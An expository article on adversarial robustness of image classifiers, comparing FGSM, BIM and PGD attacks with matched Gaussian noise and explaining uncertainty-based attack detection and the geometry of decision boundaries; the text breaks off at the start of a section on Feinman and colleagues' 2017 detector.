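# How deep networks respond to adversarial perturbations and to random Gaussian noise, and what this means for detecting attacks

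## Perturbations, uncertainty measures and what equal size means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine learning model, computed to make the model give a wrong output. In image recognition the change can be too faint for a person to notice, and the model may still assign the wrong class a probability close to 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

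Several research groups have tried to detect attacks by measuring a network's uncertainty, on the idea that the network may be more uncertain about an attacked image than about a noisy one. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this difference exists, partly because they do not all measure the same thing. A noisy image and an attacked image can be equally far from the original under one distance measure but not under another, and "uncertainty" can refer to several quantities that sometimes move in opposite directions.

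### Classifiers and attacks

An image classifier takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Two sets of test images are common in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, so $n = 784$. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so $n = 3{,}072$.

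For each class $c$ the network computes a real number $z_c$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_c$. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and the ratio of two classes' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, so a perturbation that turns this lead into a deficit of 5 switches the network from one confident answer to the other. Training lowers a loss $L(x, y)$, normally $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. An attacker with access to the network can raise the same loss by changing $x$.

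The simplest way to do so is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates, moving every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in $x$, this would be the most damaging perturbation possible under a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel. Real networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work, and they can assign high confidence to the wrong answers it produces. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images, with an average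 confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network (a deeper model whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small gradient-sign steps instead of one large one. After each step it pulls every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues describe both FGSM and PGD as attempts to solve one problem, $\max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta, y)$, where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered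 tightly, which suggests that an attacker using only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

### Matching noise to an attack

Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of an image's $n$ pixel values. To compare noise with an attack, researchers normally match the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the perturbation. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The expected squared length of the noise is $n\sigma^2$. With hundreds or thousands of pixel values, the random variation nearly averages out, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ on every draw, with a standard deviation of only about $0.7\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the length is about 2.8 on MNIST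 and 5.54 on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the CIFAR-10 figure to relate errors under noise to the distance of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

An FGSM perturbation has $n$ entries of size $\varepsilon$, so its L2 length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$ has about the same L2 length but a larger L∞ norm. FGSM changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, while the largest of 784 Gaussian draws is typically about $3.3\sigma$, and the largest of 3,072 about $3.7\sigma$. Matching on L∞ instead would make the noise less than a third as long as the attack, and it would look harmless for that reason alone. Adding $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel at random matches both norms. Goodfellow and colleagues used such noise as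 a control in training. A maxout network trained on it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, against 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images themselves.

All of this holds before clipping. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so software normally sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Take an image in which every pixel is 0.2, with $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.2$. The FGSM step moves each pixel to 0 or 0.4, so clipping doesn't change it. About 16% of the Gaussian draws fall below $-0.2$, and clipping them reduces the noise to roughly 87% of its intended length.

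Clipping has a larger effect on MNIST, because nearly all its pixels are black or white. At a pixel value of 0, clipping removes the negative half of the Gaussian draws, so the noise keeps about 71% of its length. FGSM loses only the changes at pixels where the gradient sign points out of range, and the share of such pixels depends on the network and the image. If 70% of the signs point inward, the attack keeps 84% of its length, and noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$ is about 15% shorter than the attack.

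Scaling the noise up again causes more clipping, so the correction chases itself. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact solution. They look for the scale $\eta$ at which the noise $\delta$ has the desired length $r$ after clipping:

$$\lVert \mathrm{clip}(x + \eta\delta) - x \rVert_2 = r$$

Each pixel contributes $\eta^2\delta_i^2$ to the squared length until it reaches the edge of the valid range, and a constant amount after that. The squared length is therefore piecewise linear in $\eta^2$, so sorting the pixels by the scale at which they reach the edge gives the required $\eta$ without trial and error.

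Published experiments are often less exact. CleverHans, a widely used attack library, makes clipping optional for FGSM, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains, so two experiments with the same $\varepsilon$ may have used perturbations of different L2 norms. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, were more careful. For FGSM and BIM, they computed the mean L2 norm of each attack's perturbations and scaled Gaussian noise to the same mean. For FGSM the mean was 6.22 on MNIST and 2.74 on CIFAR-10, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.22 and 0.05. Even when the means match, the adversarial and noisy versions of an individual image can have perturbations of different sizes. The noise also has to be scaled separately for each attack, because norms can vary widely between attacks. A version of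 BIM that stopped as soon as the label changed needed a mean norm of only 0.48 on CIFAR-10, less than a fifth of FGSM's. For two other attacks, which push selected pixels to their minimum or maximum value, the researchers flipped the same number of pixels at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

### Measures of uncertainty

A network with fixed weights gives one softmax vector per image, and its only measure of uncertainty is how evenly that vector spreads probability over the classes. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Each draw gives a slightly different network with its own prediction, and the spread of these predictions gives extra information about uncertainty.

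Exact Bayesian calculation is out of reach for large networks, so most of the experiments use an approximation called MC dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. MC dropout leaves it on at test time and runs the same image through the network $T$ times, which gives $T$ softmax vectors $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(T)}$ with average $\bar p$. Three measures follow directly:

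$$\text{predictive entropy} = H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

$$\text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Predictive entropy is high whenever the averaged prediction is spread out, whatever the cause. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the sampled networks' individual predictions. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and it is large only when the sampled networks disagree.

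Suppose there are two classes and two passes. If the first pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is $\log 2 = 0.693$. Each pass has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 0.693, but the mutual information is zero because the two sampled networks give identical predictions.

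| Two sampled predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | 1 − largest average probability | Variance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) relates the first two rows to the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near the input, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data, as when a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy includes both kinds, so a detector that uses it will also flag ambiguous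 but harmless images.

The third row shows a difficulty that mutual information shares with entropy. Because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, an attack that pushes the averaged prediction towards certainty in the wrong class forces both measures down. Smith and Gal point out that attacks tend to push predictions in this direction, since they work by moving probability from one class to another.

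The variation ratio, a cruder measure, is also common, but it has two definitions. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) uses $1 - f/T$, where $f$ is the number of the $T$ passes that predict the most common class. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) uses $1 - \max_c \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability of class $c$ over the passes. If every pass gives (0.6, 0.4), the first formula yields 0 and the second 0.4, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

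Dropout variance is the variance of each class probability across the passes, averaged over the $C$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\big)^2$$

Feinman and colleagues use the variance summed over the classes, with $T = 50$. Smith and Gal show that this sum is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, so it is less ad hoc than it looks. In the first row of the table, the sum is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368, so the two measures should usually give similar results.

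Attacks on networks of this kind need a small adjustment because there is no single prediction to differentiate. Rawat and colleagues averaged the softmax vectors over the passes and applied FGSM to the loss of the average. They found that the uncertainties behaved similarly when they averaged the gradients of the separate passes instead.

### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input, such as mutual information, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of the negative class (the inputs it should not flag) that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under this curve, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a random attacked input scores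 higher than a random input from the negative class. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the negative class tends to score higher than the attacked inputs.

ROC-AUC is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in use, where attacks may be rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

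The ROC-AUC also depends on which images are in the negative class. Feinman and colleagues, like Smith and Gal, include both clean and noisy images, so the result is a weighted average of the value against clean images and the value against noisy ones. With equal numbers of the two, a reported 0.75 could come from a detector that scores 0.75 against both, or from one that scores 1.0 against clean images and 0.5, which is chance, against noisy ones.

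Researchers evaluating a detector also have to specify what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack takes the detector into account, for example by maximising $L(x + \delta, y) - \lambda\, s(x + \delta)$, where $s$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. A detector that does well against FGSM or BIM may not do well against an adaptive attack. Smith and Gal cite a 2017 survey by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in which every defence examined failed, with the partial exception of the dropout uncertainty of Feinman and colleagues.

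### Wrong, unusual or attacked

Detecting adversarial examples can mean checking whether the prediction is wrong, whether the input is unusual, or whether someone attacked it. The answers often differ. A network can misread a sloppy but genuine 7 without any attack. A grainy photograph is unusual, but the network may well classify it correctly. After a failed attack, the prediction is still right even though someone tampered with the image.

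Answering the first question is enough for many purposes. In selective prediction, the system refuses the inputs with the highest uncertainty, perhaps passing them to a person, and is judged by its accuracy on the rest. Whether a refused image was noisy, ambiguous or malicious does not matter for this purpose, though it matters a great deal to an operator who wants to block the sender.

Gaussian noise of matched size is the natural control for testing whether a score detects attacks. A noisy image and an attacked image at the same L2 distance from the same original differ mainly in the direction of the change. If the score rises equally for both, it is responding to the image's movement away from clean data, and it will flag a noisy image from a bad camera as readily as an attacked one. If it rises more for the attacked image, something about the direction of the attack must be responsible.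 One proposed explanation, the off-manifold hypothesis, is that this direction leads away from the region that natural images occupy.

Matched noise is an incomplete control, however, because it seldom changes the prediction, whereas a successful attack always does. Feinman and colleagues perturbed only images that their networks had classified correctly. Their MNIST network then classified 97.2% of the noisy images correctly, but only 5.87% of the FGSM images. In a test set like that, the network misclassifies nearly all the attacked images and very few of the others, so a score that only detected errors would appear to detect attacks. Distinguishing error detection from attack detection requires another comparison group, made up of unattacked images that the network misclassifies.

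## Why random noise of the same size rarely changes the prediction

Researchers noticed the difference between the effects of noise and attacks in the first experiments on adversarial images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They reported size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt n$ for an image with $n$ pixels. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this figure is $\sigma$, so the two sizes can be compared directly.

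| MNIST network | Error on clean training images | Size of attack that gives 100% error | Error under noise, σ = 0.1 | Error under noise, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

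Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ was larger than the attack in every row, but it added almost no errors. Clipping can't explain this, because it only reduces the noise to about 0.071, which is still larger than the attacks on the first three networks.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained three networks on halves of MNIST and perturbed test images. The networks misclassified about 2% of the clean images and between 2.2% and 2.6% of the images with random noise of $\sigma = 0.06$, the same size as the attacks. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. The researchers also scaled each attack up to 0.1 and tested it on the two networks it was not designed for. These networks misclassified between 22% and 98% of the attacked images, but less than 3% of the images with random noise of that size. A direction that harms one network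 therefore harms another much more than a random direction does, so the networks must share some sensitive directions.

Training on noise does not help much against FGSM images either. Besides the random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on noise spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It misclassified 90.4% of FGSM images, about the same as a network trained without noise. They explain that independent noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient, so many noisy training images are no harder than the clean ones, and some are easier.

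### The linear case

The same dot product explains why random noise rarely changes the prediction at test time. In a two-class linear classifier, let $w$ and $b$ be the correct class's weight vector and bias minus those of the other class. The correct class then leads by $w \cdot x + b$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes this lead by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$.

FGSM chooses the sign of every $\delta_i$ so that each term lowers the lead. The terms add up to $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, or $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$, which has about the same L2 norm, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. The attack is therefore stronger than a typical draw of noise by the factor

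$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

If all $n$ weights have the same magnitude, FGSM changes the correct class's lead by $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the change from noise, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose each weight is $+0.04$ or $-0.04$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the correct class leads by 5. FGSM lowers the lead by $0.05 \times 0.04 \times 3{,}072 = 6.1$, which puts the wrong class ahead by 1.1. The change from noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so noise would have to lower the lead by 45 standard deviations to change the prediction.

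Unequal weights make the factor smaller. It is about 44 if the weights follow a normal distribution, and 1 if the classifier uses only one pixel. For an attack with a limit on its L2 norm, however, the factor is always $\sqrt n$. Such an attack moves straight along $w$, so a perturbation of length $r$ changes the lead by $r\lVert w\rVert_2$. Noise of the same length has $\sigma = r/\sqrt n$ and typically changes the lead by only $r\lVert w\rVert_2/\sqrt n$, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$, typically at an angle of about 89 degrees.

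Shallow models can also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but a maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight segments along the FGSM direction, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that adversarial images might be scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals.

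### The √n theorem and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned the linear argument into a theorem for two classes. Let $d$ be the distance from an image to the decision boundary, which is also the length of the smallest successful attack. Let $r_\mu$ be the greatest length at which random noise flips the label with a probability of at most $\mu$. The noise in the theorem has a fixed length and a uniformly random direction, which in high dimensions is almost the same as Gaussian noise. For $\mu < 1/12$, the averages over all images satisfy

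$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\mu)}}\;\bar d \;\le\; \bar r_\mu \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1-12\mu}}\;\bar d$$

For $\mu = 0.01$, the bounds are $0.31\sqrt n$ and $1.07\sqrt n$ times the average distance. For an image with $n = 2{,}500$ pixels, noise must be at least 15 times as large as the smallest attack before it flips more than 1% of labels.

The researchers illustrate this with synthetic images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. All pixels are slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels. The researchers chose the brightness difference so that the distance to the boundary stayed at 0.1 for every image size. Yet the length of random noise that the classifier could tolerate grew with the number of pixels.

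A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to attacks that are partly random. They pick a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and look for the smallest perturbation within it that changes the label. With $m = n$ this is an ordinary attack, and with $m = 1$ it is a search along one random line. If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation has a length of about

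$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;d$$

This estimate is accurate with high probability once $m$ reaches a few hundred. For $m = 1$ the bounds are much wider, since a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. Because of the square root, an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest adversarial one, which may still be hard to see.

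For a curved boundary, the theorem requires the curvature to be small. The researchers define the curvature $\kappa$ as $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on both sides, even where the boundary bends most. The condition is

$$\kappa\, d \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

where $\zeta$ depends on $m$ and on the required probability, and is close to 1 for large $m$. The length of the smallest perturbation then stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times the flat-boundary value, up to factors that are also close to 1 for large $m$. With many classes, only the boundaries with nearby classes have to meet the condition.

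The condition is demanding because a random perturbation moves nearly parallel to the boundary. To reach a flat boundary at distance $d$, it travels about $\sqrt{n/m}\,d$. Over a distance $s$ parallel to the boundary, a surface with radius of curvature $R$ bends by about $s^2/2R$. If $R$ is $5(n/m)d$, the bend is about $d/10$ and hardly matters. If $R$ were a hundred times smaller, the bend would be larger than $d$ and the formula would fail.

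To see whether real networks have flat enough boundaries, the researchers measured the smallest perturbations in random subspaces for 1,000 images per network and divided their lengths by the predicted length. With $m = n/100$, the average ratio for LeNet, a small early network, was 1.05 on MNIST and 1.10 on CIFAR-10. It was 1.04 for two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These ratios are close to 1, but the measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions. For pure noise, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which the boundaries look nearly flat except where several classes meet.

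The subspace does not have to be truly random. Fawzi and colleagues built perturbations from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. These patterns spanned about 1/228 of the dimensions, and a combination of them too faint to see fooled the network.

### The half-space formula

Ford and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started from a network's error rate under noise and asked how far away the nearest adversarial image should be. Assume again that the boundary is flat, so that the errors fill a half-space at distance $d$ from the clean image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of dimensions, and it causes an error when it exceeds $d$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,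 the error rate $\mu$ and the distance are

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far as the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, so an error at 0.23 would be unremarkable.

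Noise of typical length $r$ has $\sigma = r/\sqrt n$, so its error rate is

$$\mu(r) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt n}{r}\right)$$

| Length of noise | MNIST (n = 784) | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10d | 0.26% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | practically 0 |
| 24d | 12% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 167d | 43% | 37% | 1% |

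On CIFAR-10, random noise ten times as long as the smallest attack causes an error about once in 70 million draws. The boundaries with the other nine classes could all be at the same distance, but that would raise the rate at most ninefold.

Adversarial regions can be large even if random noise rarely lands in them. In the half-space model, errors occupy half of the input space, and noise of the attack's size misses them only because nearly all of its length is parallel to the decision boundary. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that attacks must be a small subset of all perturbations, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would include one. This is correct if we count only perturbations of the attack's own size.

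Random noise of the same size rarely changes the prediction because very few directions are adversarial. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that the Gaussian density depends only on a vector's length, so an adversarial perturbation is exactly as likely as any other single vector of the same length. They trained a network on 66 million synthetic images of curves, 60 by 60 pixels, to recognise which curves cross themselves. PGD with an L2 norm of only 0.15 cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, while Gaussian noise of the same length did far less damage.

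Their experiment is also relevant to the off-manifold hypothesis. Because they had the program that generated the curves, they could restrict PGD to images the program could produce, and accuracy fell only to 94.8%. Most successful attacks on this network therefore had to leave the region of genuine images. Pixel noise of the same length also leaves that region but is much less harmful. Since leaving the region is not enough to cause an error, there is no obvious reason why a score that measures only distance from the data would separate attacks from noise.

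### Tests on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be $2.33\sigma$ from the image.

Most points in their plot lie close to this line, but each point shows the medians for 50 images, which hides some of the variation between individual images. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the plot can't confirm the formula for images that tolerate noise above about $\sigma = 0.43$, where the predicted distance passes 1.

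The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Its boundary was farther away than its performance under noise would suggest. Compared with ordinary training, both adversarial training and training on noisy images increased the distance to the boundary and the tolerable $\sigma$, but adversarial training had more effect on the distance and noise training had more effect on $\sigma$. Adversarial training still produced large gains under noise. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy under shot noise, a common type of sensor noise, from 59.3% to 82.8%.

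Individual images fit the formula less closely. On one ImageNet photograph, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the researchers let PGD aim for any wrong class, it found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at just 0.024. If the "indri" region were a half-space at that distance, it would contain 38% of the noisy copies. The researchers give no noise error rate for "indri", so it is unclear whether noise often produces that label or the region is much narrower than a half-space.

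For a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.04$, the paper gives an error rate of 0.21%, a predicted distance of 0.081 and a measured distance of 0.159. The first two figures don't quite agree. An error rate of 0.21% implies a distance of 0.115, and a distance of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so a decimal point may be misplaced. The measured distance exceeds the prediction either way. The prediction is closer for another CIFAR-10 image, which has an error rate of about 1.7% at $\sigma = 0.05$. The formula gives a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12.

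MNIST is a clear exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small perturbations reached only 78.2% accuracy under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to apply a threshold to each pixel. If the threshold is 0.5, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across it, but noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ moves about 5% of them across. The response is then far from linear, and the link between noise and attacks no longer holds.

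One relation between noise and attacks holds for every classifier, however curved its boundary. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much probability lies near a set. Among all error regions that noise hits with probability $\mu$, a half-space has the fewest points nearby. If $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images must lie within

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

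of an error. This is the same expression as before, but now it limits the distance from a noisy image and not from the clean one. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, even though nearly all of them get the right label. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from each copy. In all five networks they studied, the typical distances were already close to the theoretical maximum. A network can therefore resist attacks on noisy images only if it makes almost no errors under noise.

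### Shallow and deep errors

These results suggest that noise and attacks often reach the same error region. Ford and colleagues show this directly for the CIFAR-10 image with the 1.7% error rate by averaging many noisy copies that the network misclassified. Averaging cancels the sideways movements, which differ between copies, and keeps their shared movement towards the boundary. The average was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. The network still misclassified it, so random sampling had in effect produced an adversarial image. In other cases, however, PGD and noise led to different wrong classes.

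On CIFAR-10, random noise as long as the distance to a flat decision boundary changes the correct class's lead by only about 2%. With two classes and a lead of 5, the correct class's probability stays at about 99.3%. An attack of the same length removes the lead and brings both probabilities to 50%, and a slightly longer one makes the network confident in the wrong class.

Noise has to be much longer than an adversarial perturbation to cause errors, and even then it barely crosses the decision boundary. For the image with the 1.7% error rate, the half-space model implies that noisy copies on the wrong side are on average only 0.018 past the boundary. The network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4% for the PGD error just beyond the boundary, and 99% after a further move of 0.07 in the same direction. Most errors from noise should therefore have low confidence. An attack that stops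 as soon as the label changes should also produce low confidence, while one that uses the largest perturbation allowed can produce much higher confidence. A detector based on uncertainty might therefore catch the first kind of attack but miss the second, depending on how the network behaves beyond the boundary.

Networks with nearly linear responses typically have high confidence beyond the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues compared them with a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from learned centres. That network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images perturbed with FGSM, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Their maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of pure Gaussian noise inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A network can therefore produce a confident output far from any real image and without an attack.

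The same geometry makes it hard for noise to undo an attack. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), by Tabacof and Valle, reports 125 trials on each of three classifiers, with Gaussian noise added to both original and adversarial images. Only noise considerably stronger than the original attack pushed the adversarial images completely out of the wrong class. Random noise of length $s$ will almost never bring back an image that is a distance $s$ past a flat boundary, just as it will almost never push a clean image across the boundary from a distance $s$ in front of it.

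### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of the half-space formula on networks from 2025 or 2026, but recent work compares attacks and noise on more modern architectures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 229 models on seven datasets, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It compared accuracy under attack with the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations of limited size. Adversarial training usually improved both. Training aimed at random perturbations kept accuracy on clean images higher but gave less protection against attacks.

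The half-space model may explain this asymmetry. Moving the boundary away from the data protects against both attacks and noise, but short noise almost never reaches the boundary, so training on it should do little to move the boundary. Longer noise should work better, and it did in Kindermans and Staats's curve experiment. They trained with $\sigma = 0.08$, which gives noise 32 times as long as their attack, and accuracy under the attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. If the boundary is 0.15 away, noise of this size crosses it in about 3% of draws, often enough for the network to learn from. They expect less benefit on natural images, where labels are less clean and data is scarcer.

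Some networks are more sensitive to noise because of how their input images are scaled. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, whose vision transformers are vulnerable to Gaussian noise. Before an image enters the network, software divides each colour channel by a fixed number. CLIP's divisors are about 0.26 to 0.28, while another common setting uses 0.5. The smaller divisors make the upper limit on the network's sensitivity 1.91 times as high. In an otherwise identical network, they would let smaller attacks and less noise change the prediction, but the ratio between the sizes needed would stay the same.

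Independent Gaussian noise is also only one kind of noise. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for the noise distribution that causes the most errors within a size limit. They prove that accuracy under this worst noise lies between accuracy under the best attack and accuracy under any fixed distribution included in the search. If the search allows distributions that always return the same perturbation for a given image, the worst noise is the best attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the noise they found caused more errors than commonly used distributions. A detector that ignores Gaussian noise may therefore still raise false alarms on natural noise whose pattern points towards the decision boundary.

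## Feinman and colleagues, 2017: higher uncertainty under attack than under matched noise

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on clean images and on images with matched noise. They pointed out that nobody knew how an earlier detector, a small extra network trained to recognise attacks, would respond to random noise. Their own detector had to avoid flagging noisy images. In their experiments, the classifier was usually more uncertain about attacked images than about noisy ones, with one large exception. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the same test design and reran the detector on new networks.

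### The off-manifold hypothesis

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels, where each class has its own piece. Moving along the manifold changes what the image shows, so that a 3 might gradually become an 8. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's prediction but not what a person sees, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it pushes the image off the manifold.

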